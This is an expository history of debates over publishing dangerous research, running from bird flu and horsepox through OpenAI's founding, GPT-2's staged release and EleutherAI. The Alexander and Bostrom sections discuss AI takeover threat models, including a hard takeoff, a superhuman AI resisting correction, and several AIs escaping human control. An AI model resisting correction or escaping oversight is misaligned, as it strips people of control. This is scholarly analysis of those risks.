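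The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001, whether the journals should print the papers. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend removing the details needed to repeat the work. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal power over publication. The journals and the researchers agreed anyway, though *Science* wanted a written plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

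The agreement on publication ended much sooner. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva called for full publication. The US government then asked its board to consider revised versions of the papers, and in March the members voted unanimously to publish one and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. They had concluded that the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and had failed to find any agency willing to pass the details to the right people. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work". Both papers appeared in full that year.

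The case for publishing was stronger here than it had been for fission, because health officials could look for the same mutations in wild birds and get early warning of a pandemic. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares nature to a second attacker. Publishing the details may help someone trying to make a dangerous virus, but withholding them makes it harder for public health workers to spot one that evolves naturally.

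After the reversal, American officials issued a policy in March 2012 that required agencies to look for possible misuse earlier, before they funded a project and while it was under way, when they could still change the work or stop it. Officials added further reviews over the next decade, but all of these rules applied only to government-funded research.

### Horsepox, 2018

The next big dispute fell outside those rules. With funding from Tonix, an American drug company, David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta in Canada made horsepox virus using pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Scientists believed the virus was extinct. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people, but it is related to smallpox, a human disease that the world had eradicated.

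Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, and the company announced it the following March. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Journals reject papers for many reasons, so the rejections do not prove that the editors thought the paper was dangerous.

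In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018), two of the scientists acknowledged that someone could use such methods to make smallpox. They thought this made the work important to the agencies that guard against the disease, since securing the last known samples no longer guarantees that nobody else can obtain the virus. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that the paper made smallpox technically easier to produce and that the benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that Tonix's plan to use horsepox as a smallpox vaccine had a weak scientific basis and an even weaker business case.

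Diane DiEuliis and Gigi Gronvall thought the paper added less to the danger. In a correction to their 2018 assessment, they wrote that much of the information was already in print, so publication might help only people with experience. Their argument makes misuse by amateurs less worrying, but not misuse by a government weapons programme.

In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, proposed a better system for checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, because the existing one did not cover most suppliers. He wanted a defence that would protect people whether or not scientists published dangerous findings, and such a system would be the closest equivalent to a software patch.

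### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary that effective altruists use for these cases. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. Specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, can be hazardous. So can a general idea, because a skilled developer may be able to work out the details, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also increase a risk, since an attacker has many options and may not know which are promising.

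By 1940 it was too late for Szilard to hide the idea of a chain reaction, but he could still withhold data. In the horsepox case, Esvelt says, journalists added to the hazard by spelling out what the published methods implied. Critics who publicly condemn a paper can do the same. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an enemy may take the secrecy as a sign that the information is valuable. He also says he is listing possible harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

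### The unilateralist's curse

Joliot could end the fission pact by himself, though almost everyone else had agreed to it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this happens even among well-meaning people. Suppose several groups each have the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group estimates the value of publishing, with some error. Most correctly decide not to publish, but the group with the highest estimate may do so, making the result available to everyone.

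If each group has a probability p of publishing, it has a probability 1−p of holding back. If n groups decide independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1−p)^n, so the probability that at least one publishes is

1−(1−p)^n.

If ten groups are each 5% likely to publish, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one publishes. With fifty such groups, that chance rises to 92%, even though no group is more reckless than before.

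The formula exaggerates the danger if the groups are not independent. Scientists in one field read the same papers and talk to each other, and if they tend to make the same mistakes, ten groups may behave more like two or three. The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Gregory Lewis asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether that episode was a case of the curse. One company and one journal were enough to get the work done and published, but Tonix also had a product to sell. AI companies may also publish a model's weights to gain customers or hurt a rival. A company with such motives may publish even if it judges the risk correctly, so the curse is only part of the problem.

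Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by pooling their evidence, demanding a wider margin of benefit before acting, or accepting a majority vote. They count the 1974 pause and Asilomar as a success for group decision-making. If any single group could forbid publication, too little would be published, because the most pessimistic group would decide for everyone.

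### The case against too much secrecy

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have worked badly in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. The philosophers reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public. They also suggest that past scholars were often too obedient, so the unilateralist's curse may have done some good by offsetting that habit.

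*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. It claims that in areas that do call for caution, such as weapons technology, people widely understand the harms and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Fission fits that claim poorly, because Joliot acted partly on principle and even Fermi and Bohr doubted in early 1939 that anyone could build a bomb.

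The objection is stronger when it concerns evidence, because outsiders can't check whether a finding is dangerous if it is kept secret. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not stop. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, which limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. Lewis and colleagues recount that when other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that existing antitoxins did work. The secrecy had delayed the discovery that the toxin was much less of a threat than it had seemed.

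Some effective altruists make the same complaint about their own movement. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes information hazards as a major obstacle to sound reasoning among effective altruists who work on pandemics. When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement, asked biosecurity experts about the problem for its *Anonymous answers*, they disagreed with one another, and several wanted more open discussion of threats. Lewis and colleagues look for options between full secrecy and full publication, such as checking who receives the information. The bird flu board wanted such checks, but the plan failed because there was no organisation to carry them out.

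### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to replace general arguments about openness with a list of questions to investigate. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the paper. They ask how much publication increases what attackers and defenders can each do. The table summarizes their main factors.

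| Question | Attackers gain more if | Defenders gain more if |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have the knowledge anyway? | Defenders already have it | Attackers already have it |
| Who can use it? | It is enough by itself to cause harm | Attackers would still need rare skills or equipment |
| Will publication bring more work on defences? | Few people take up the problem | Many capable people do |
| Does a defence exist? | No, or the attack overwhelms it | Yes, and it is cheap |
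| How does the defence spread? | Millions of people must change their habits | One operator can make the change for everyone |

Publishing dangerous knowledge most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone".

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want to exclude this argument because every group could use it to excuse itself. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Whether to allow the argument is central to the dispute over open models, because people who judge a release by its marginal risk usually count what others have published or are about to publish. Counting others' publications makes more sense when rivals will ignore any common rule, because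 one group's restraint then protects nobody. Szilard and Fermi had a version of this argument after the first French paper appeared. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep, while Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the exact number of neutrons.

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in physical locks can be much harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier broken the Clipper chip, published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Disclosure helps defenders even less with nuclear weapons, because a design for a machine that enriches uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

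Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many harms from AI would be more like flaws in locks, which are hard to fix, than flaws in software, which can be updated. AI can imitate people, so its misusers often exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects AI-made speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Some defenders are large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves, so they learn little from publication.

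They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and offered no measurements. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the benefits of openness for science, the economy and public oversight of AI laboratories. They acknowledge that these benefits could justify publishing research even if it makes misuse somewhat worse.

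Their analysis also distinguishes between the insights, code and weights in an AI release. A new scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who can't afford to train the model, a group that grows as training costs rise.

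## OpenAI's founding and the first argument over open AI, 2015 to 2018

AI researchers were arguing about openness well before Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. The argument began in December 2015, when a group of Silicon Valley investors and researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory and promised to give its work away. They thought that spreading AI widely would prevent a dangerous monopoly. Critics who worried about AI safety replied that openness would mostly help the least careful developer. Within a month, one of OpenAI's founders had privately agreed with part of this criticism.

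### The case for many AIs

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that led the field. Altman's message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' emails from court files and company posts. In June Altman proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it for "individual empowerment". Musk was more alarmed than Altman. In early 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he believed its philosophy was that one mind should rule the world.

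The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes their statement that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

Musk and Altman explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman expected AI to surpass human intelligence, and he feared a single AI or owner vastly more powerful than everyone else. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that humanity already restrains its bad members because most people are good and can act together, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If Dr. Evil had the only powerful AI, he said, nothing could counteract it. Altman promised that anything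 OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

His comparison with human society works only if defence is about as easy as attack. Decent people in a town can restrain a burglar, but they can do little about someone who releases a new disease.

In private the founders were more cautious. Altman had told Musk in June that they would keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

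### Alexander's reply

Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many effective altruists read, published his essay six days after the announcement. He quoted the founding statement without the word "safely", which made the founders sound more reckless than they were. By 2026 he had become neutral on open models.

He began with a fable in which some far-sighted people in the 1920s feared that one nation would get the atomic bomb first. They found a design that anybody could build from car parts, but a small mistake would blow up half the world. To prevent a monopoly, they sent the instructions to every household, and within a week everyone was dead.

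The argument behind the fable compares two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral skips the testing to finish first, so he wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it on his own supercomputer while Dr. Good is still testing, so the least careful developer in the world decides how soon AI is switched on.

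Alexander granted that this would matter much less if AI improved slowly. People would have time to correct mistakes, many AIs of similar strength would exist, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. But he worried about a "hard takeoff". In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. With so little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody could control, he thought giving everyone their own would be pointless.

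His evidence for a hard takeoff came mostly from biology. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. He inferred that once developers found a few basic principles, they might reach and then surpass human intelligence mainly by adding hardware. The second half of his example is weak, since human brains changed little between the spear and the bomb. People developed nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge over many generations, a slower process than the one he feared.

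Alexander also doubted that anyone would be able to "use" a superhuman AI for good or evil, because programs often do what their makers said rather than what they meant. Google Maps still occasionally sent drivers towards a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google could fix the map, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being fixed, and tests on a weak version might not show how a strong one would behave. Dr. Good would therefore need a long period of careful testing, which he would lose by publishing. Alexander joked that if Dr. Evil managed to control the first superintelligence, people should celebrate, because it would mean somebody could control it.

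Finally, Alexander asked whether a monopoly would be bad enough to justify this risk. If AI developed slowly, he thought a dominant company would be no worse than Microsoft, which competitors overtook while the government threatened to break it up. Poor people would still get good AI, since software costs almost nothing to copy. He thought a company could overpower the government only in a fast takeoff, when its AI grew too quickly for officials to react. But in that case, if people could still control their AIs, publishing the research would give Dr. Evil the same power. Alexander said he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google's Larry Page, but he thought the difference mattered far less than human extinction.

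This part of the essay has aged worst. A company might gain power over several years, too fast for courts and legislators to respond but too slowly to count as a hard takeoff. A government might also be the monopolist or its partner, but Alexander treated governments only as a check on companies. Still, Alexander was right that OpenAI's founders had not said clearly which kind of monopoly they feared or how openness would prevent it.

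### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, a leading researcher who had left Google to join OpenAI, replied within an hour.

He accepted Alexander's logic. If a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware build unsafe AI. OpenAI should therefore "start being less open" as it came closer to building AI. He took the name OpenAI as a promise that everyone would benefit from AI once it was built, and he thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruiting researchers for the time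 being, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Three weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that all of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone. Under Sutskever's version of the promise, people would get the benefits of the work but not the work itself. Brockman made the same distinction in March, in answers he drafted for a fact checker at *Wired* magazine. He wrote that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later hold back a dangerous technology while still giving away the benefits. Under this approach, the developer keeps control of the technology and decides what the benefits are and who gets them. OpenAI's founders had objected to Google having that kind of power.

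OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company, to show he had understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The exchange supports that point, but Musk's one-word reply in 2016 is weak evidence of what he would have thought of the commercial company OpenAI later became.

### Bostrom's analysis

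A few months later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had already written about information hazards, addressed the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016). He knew of no earlier academic treatment. He pointed out that a laboratory can be open about some things and secret about others, and that in theory it could even let outsiders follow its meetings through webcams and microphones in its offices. He judged each kind of openness separately.

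| What a developer shares | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and warnings about risk | Good, if they don't reveal too much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because rivals who trust each other have less reason to rush |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Science, algorithms and source code | Good in the near term, but dangerous if rivals are close when advanced AI arrives |

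He thought almost any openness was desirable in the near term because it would let more people use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure whether it would speed up later research, since companies invest less in ideas that competitors can copy. But companies also have selfish reasons to publish. Talented researchers want their work seen, so a laboratory that lets them publish can hire better people, which was Sutskever's reason too.

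Bostrom was concerned with two long-term problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions that control such AI to use it for the common good. Musk and Altman had focused on the political problem, and Alexander on the control problem.

Openness might bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers already shared most of their work, so they would gain less from extra openness than researchers making AI more powerful would. How bad an earlier arrival would be depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want powerful AI soon, if it would save lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would rather wait and reduce the risk of extinction.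 Bostrom thought openness would speed up research only modestly, so he considered its effect on timing fairly small.

He was much more worried about how close the race would be. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, the leader can't get far ahead. Suppose a team has a working AI but needs six more months to design and test its controls. With a two-year lead, it can finish that work and still be first. If its rivals are a month behind, waiting means losing first place to a team that may be less careful. A close race also puts a developer at a disadvantage if its safety measures make its AI weaker. A safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one is useful only to a team with a big lead. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, as in the unilateralist's curse.

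This is a better argument than Alexander's story about Dr. Amoral because it doesn't depend on anyone being reckless. Even a careful developer may cut its testing short if it believes a rival would be worse.

Bostrom also answered Altman's claim that many AIs would keep each other in check. He wrote that several AIs might all escape human control, and that competition among members of our own species did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside us. Laboratories that build on the same published code may also produce AIs with the same flaw. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, such as a cheap engineered microbe that could devastate the natural environment, a world with many independent powers is more likely to contain one that uses it.

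Some of Bostrom's arguments favour openness. Outsiders can find safety problems that developers overlook, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works. Outsiders may also care more about safety than insiders, who have stronger reasons to want a more powerful product. Developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to rush. But overall, he thought a closer race would probably increase existential risk. In the version he published in 2017, he recommended partial openness, with outsiders able to contribute to a project's safety work and oversee its plans.

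### What openness does to small groups

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. But he thought it could also help a small group take control, depending on what developers are short of. If they lack ideas, a small group could win by adding the last missing idea to those already published. If they lack computing power, the advantage would go to governments, large companies and anyone else who can pay for it.

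He illustrated the first possibility with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A researcher who works alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry).

A team of *n* researchers finds it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny).

Success requires all *k* ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the team with probability q^k. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

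For example, if *ry* is 0.1 and the team has ten members, *p* is about 9.5% and *q* about 63%. If the AI requires only one idea, the team is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If it requires five ideas and everybody works in secret, the lone researcher's chance falls to about 0.0008% and the team's to about 10%, which makes the team about 12,900 times as likely to succeed.

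If other researchers have already published four of the five ideas, the team's advantage drops from a factor of 12,900 to 6.6. Ten people working separately, each a "guy in a garage" as Bostrom put it, would have a 63% chance that at least one of them found the missing idea, the same as the team. If none of the ideas had been published, their combined chance of building the AI would have been less than 0.01%.

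Bostrom saw that result as a warning because a few people who happened to have the last idea might gain enormous power without anyone having chosen them, though a supporter of open AI might welcome it. The model also assumes that the winner already has enough hardware to run the AI. Without that hardware, the person in the garage could lose despite having all five ideas.

### Disagreement in the safety community

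AI safety researchers did not all agree with Alexander. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that many people were justifiably afraid of one organisation controlling AGI and choosing its values, while many others feared misuse. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness would both be very bad. Like Bostrom, she proposed different rules for different kinds of information. Sharing papers and data would be fairly safe, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. Releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. But a developer might publish the part of the code that states the AI's objective, so that the public could check what the system was for, and withhold the part that makes the AI good at achieving it.

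Her proposal assumes that an AI's objective is written in readable code, but the behaviour of today's models depends mostly on their weights, so the public would learn less from seeing the objective than she hoped.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, was harsher. According to the post, DeepMind had once had a large enough lead to slow down and check its work, but OpenAI had removed that safety margin by becoming a credible competitor, and was helping others catch up by publishing its results. But the writer thought it more likely that research was nowhere near superintelligence, and accepted that openness was good in that case.

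Effective altruists were among OpenAI's funders as well as its critics, and the post also criticised their part in the project. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant to date to OpenAI, in return for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. It wanted to influence the laboratory and did not think OpenAI was short of money. The post's writer had not met anybody in the AI risk community who would personally defend OpenAI's original plan.

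### Ideas or computing power

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He wrote that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people. His view was close to Alexander's and to the version of Bostrom's model in which a final insight decides who wins the race.

By the middle of 2017 Sutskever had largely changed his mind. In June he estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster could run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single big one, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Then several groups learned to run one experiment on hundreds of processors, and the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete grew 10 to 100 times larger. In July he wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors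 to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000.

Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers with enough hardware to find them. In Bostrom's model, this means *r* varies between researchers. A researcher at Google finds more good ideas per year than an equally clever person with a laptop, because they can test more ideas at full scale.

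Openness was also helping Google, the company that OpenAI's founders had wanted to restrain. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk he suspected that computing power was necessary to reach AGI and might even be sufficient. He argued that a large company could copy a published advance almost immediately and use it at a scale that OpenAI couldn't afford. If OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, he said, its open research might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

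The founders had relied on published research to spread power, but it could not do that when so few organisations had the computers to use it. Bostrom had written in 2016 that openness about ideas would bring influence closer in line with existing wealth if hardware was scarce.

The same facts weaken Alexander's argument. In his story Dr. Amoral already has a supercomputer, but only a few organisations could afford one large enough. Publishing a paper therefore did not let the most careless person in the world set the pace, though it might still help the most careless large company or government.

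However, Alexander and Bostrom were writing about ideas and code, and did not consider weights separately. As training became more expensive, publishing papers did less to spread power or to equip careless developers. Publishing weights did more of both, because users did not have to pay for the training themselves. The first argument over open AI therefore applies better to open-weight models than to the research papers people were arguing about at the time.

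The evidence on the other premises is mixed. AI has improved over many years through a long series of weaker systems, rather than going from a cow's intelligence to a god's in a month. Many developers now have powerful models, as Musk and Altman hoped. This is evidence against a hard takeoff from a low level of ability, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, once AI can do most AI research itself.

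### The end of the founding promise

Hardware was expensive, and OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, while as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors in total. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company but fought over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk wrote in emails that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly.

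In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI. They wrote that they had founded OpenAI to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. Alexander had treated rule by a single company as a remote danger, but less than two years later OpenAI's founders were arguing about it, and publishing research did not settle who would run the laboratory.

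Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The nonprofit controlled the company and was entitled to any returns above that limit. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit has since given up almost three-quarters of its control to investors and employees. OpenAI's latest mission statement drops the word "safely", which had been in all its earlier tax filings.

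The policy on publishing had changed sooner. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI, warning that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. He suggested this might be another reason to change course, and Brockman agreed completely. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it still published most of its research but expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns". It also said it would put more emphasis on sharing research about safety, policy and standards, much as Bostrom had recommended.

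## Staged release and open replication, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019, ten months after the Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2, the first model it withheld. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with believable prose about half the time on familiar subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later helped found Anthropic.

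OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other laboratories could reproduce the model, but hoped a delay would give AI researchers time to work out rules for publishing, as biologists and security researchers had long tried to do.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In May OpenAI dropped its refusal to release the full model and adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions and look for misuse after each one. Meanwhile, it gave the full model to four research institutions. One of them, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found the text each version generated. The idea of staged release came up again in 2026 in the debate over models that find software flaws.

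| Release in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full version was twice the size of the previous one but scored only 0.19 higher, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release it. This was an early argument from marginal risk. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in May, when it said that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version.

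The partners showed that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxists. In another Cornell study, a person picked out the better samples of GPT-2's articles, and 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

Detection looked difficult. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that mistook 5% of human-written posts for machine text would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million.

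OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" during the nine months. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so. It admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. A lack of reports is also weaker evidence against misuse for a downloaded model than for a hosted service. Still, no large disinformation campaign built on GPT-2 has come to light since.

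### Publicity or precaution

Many researchers were annoyed from the first day. OpenAI had let journalists try GPT-2 before the announcement, while most scientists could not check its results. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at Nvidia, accused the company on Twitter of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he approved of a gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Clark replied that the field would need practice for handling riskier systems later.

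Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, had told *The Verge* that models like GPT-2 could fill the web with plausible prose and drown out everyone else. But in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) he set out a case for releasing GPT-2, because he thought that side had received little careful attention. He didn't claim to know which side was right.

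Hugh Zhang, then a student at Stanford, wrote that society had coped with faked photographs because everyone knew that Photoshop existed, so OpenAI should let people get used to faked text too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* was a direct reply to him. The comparison with Photoshop is incomplete, because a person has to make each fake photograph, whereas a language model can write thousands of messages unattended.

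GPT-2 did little visible damage, and people who dislike AI safety warnings still cite it as a false alarm. That criticism is partly fair, but OpenAI had said it was uncertain, and its caution delayed the largest version by nine months. The complaint about scientific norms has held up better, because OpenAI soon stopped releasing its language models altogether.

### Two replications, two decisions

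Staged release works only if nobody else publishes a comparable model first. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute had decided to hold back their largest models.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt GPT-2 from the published paper and trained his version for about a week on Google's chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he said he would release it. He decided not to after talking with OpenAI and with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI catastrophe, who persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. He came to agree that someone in his position might one day have something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of stopping to consult each other.

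His model was poor. *Addendum* reports that it had an error score of 109 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 8.6 for OpenAI's. He still kept his model private, because publishing it would have undermined his argument.

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language models, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if they could do it, a great many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. The students were probably right to think that publishing would do more good than harm, though their decision otherwise resembled the unilateralist's curse.

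### EleutherAI

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time it planned not to release the weights. Customers could send requests to the model through OpenAI's servers. The company said that selling access would pay for research, that few people could run so large a model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily this way. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025.

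Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI that July, as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so the volunteers assembled their own, called the Pile. CoreWeave, a cloud company, later lent them processors and asked them in return to thank it publicly and publish the weights. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that CoreWeave was also excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

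EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, that June. GPT-J performed about as well as the similarly sized version of GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, was for a time the largest open language model, though it had only about a ninth as many parameters as the full GPT-3.

Several of these volunteers believed that AI might destroy humanity. Their retrospective calls alignment, the work of making AI follow human values, perhaps the most important problem of our lifetime. They published anyway, and EleutherAI explained why in a post called *Why Release A Large Language Model?*

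Their main reason was research. They thought the first transformative AI might be a much larger GPT-3, with no new scientific insight in its design. They argued that safety researchers should therefore study large models while these were still harmless, since some abilities didn't appear in smaller ones. GPT-3 had existed for a year without a catastrophe, so they were confident that another model of that size wouldn't cause one. They said they would keep a quadrillion-parameter model private if they somehow had one, because nobody could know what it might do.

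They also thought secrecy had already failed. In their estimate, OpenAI did over 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because every rich laboratory learned from it that a simple design would work if it was big enough. They expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and those actors could pay for their own models.

In the argument about safety research, "This model already exists and we are still alive" is a good reason to publish a copy of last year's model, but it doesn't apply to the next one. The argument about dangerous actors assumes that they are rich. If much of the harm comes from people who could never train a model but can download one, publication matters much more.

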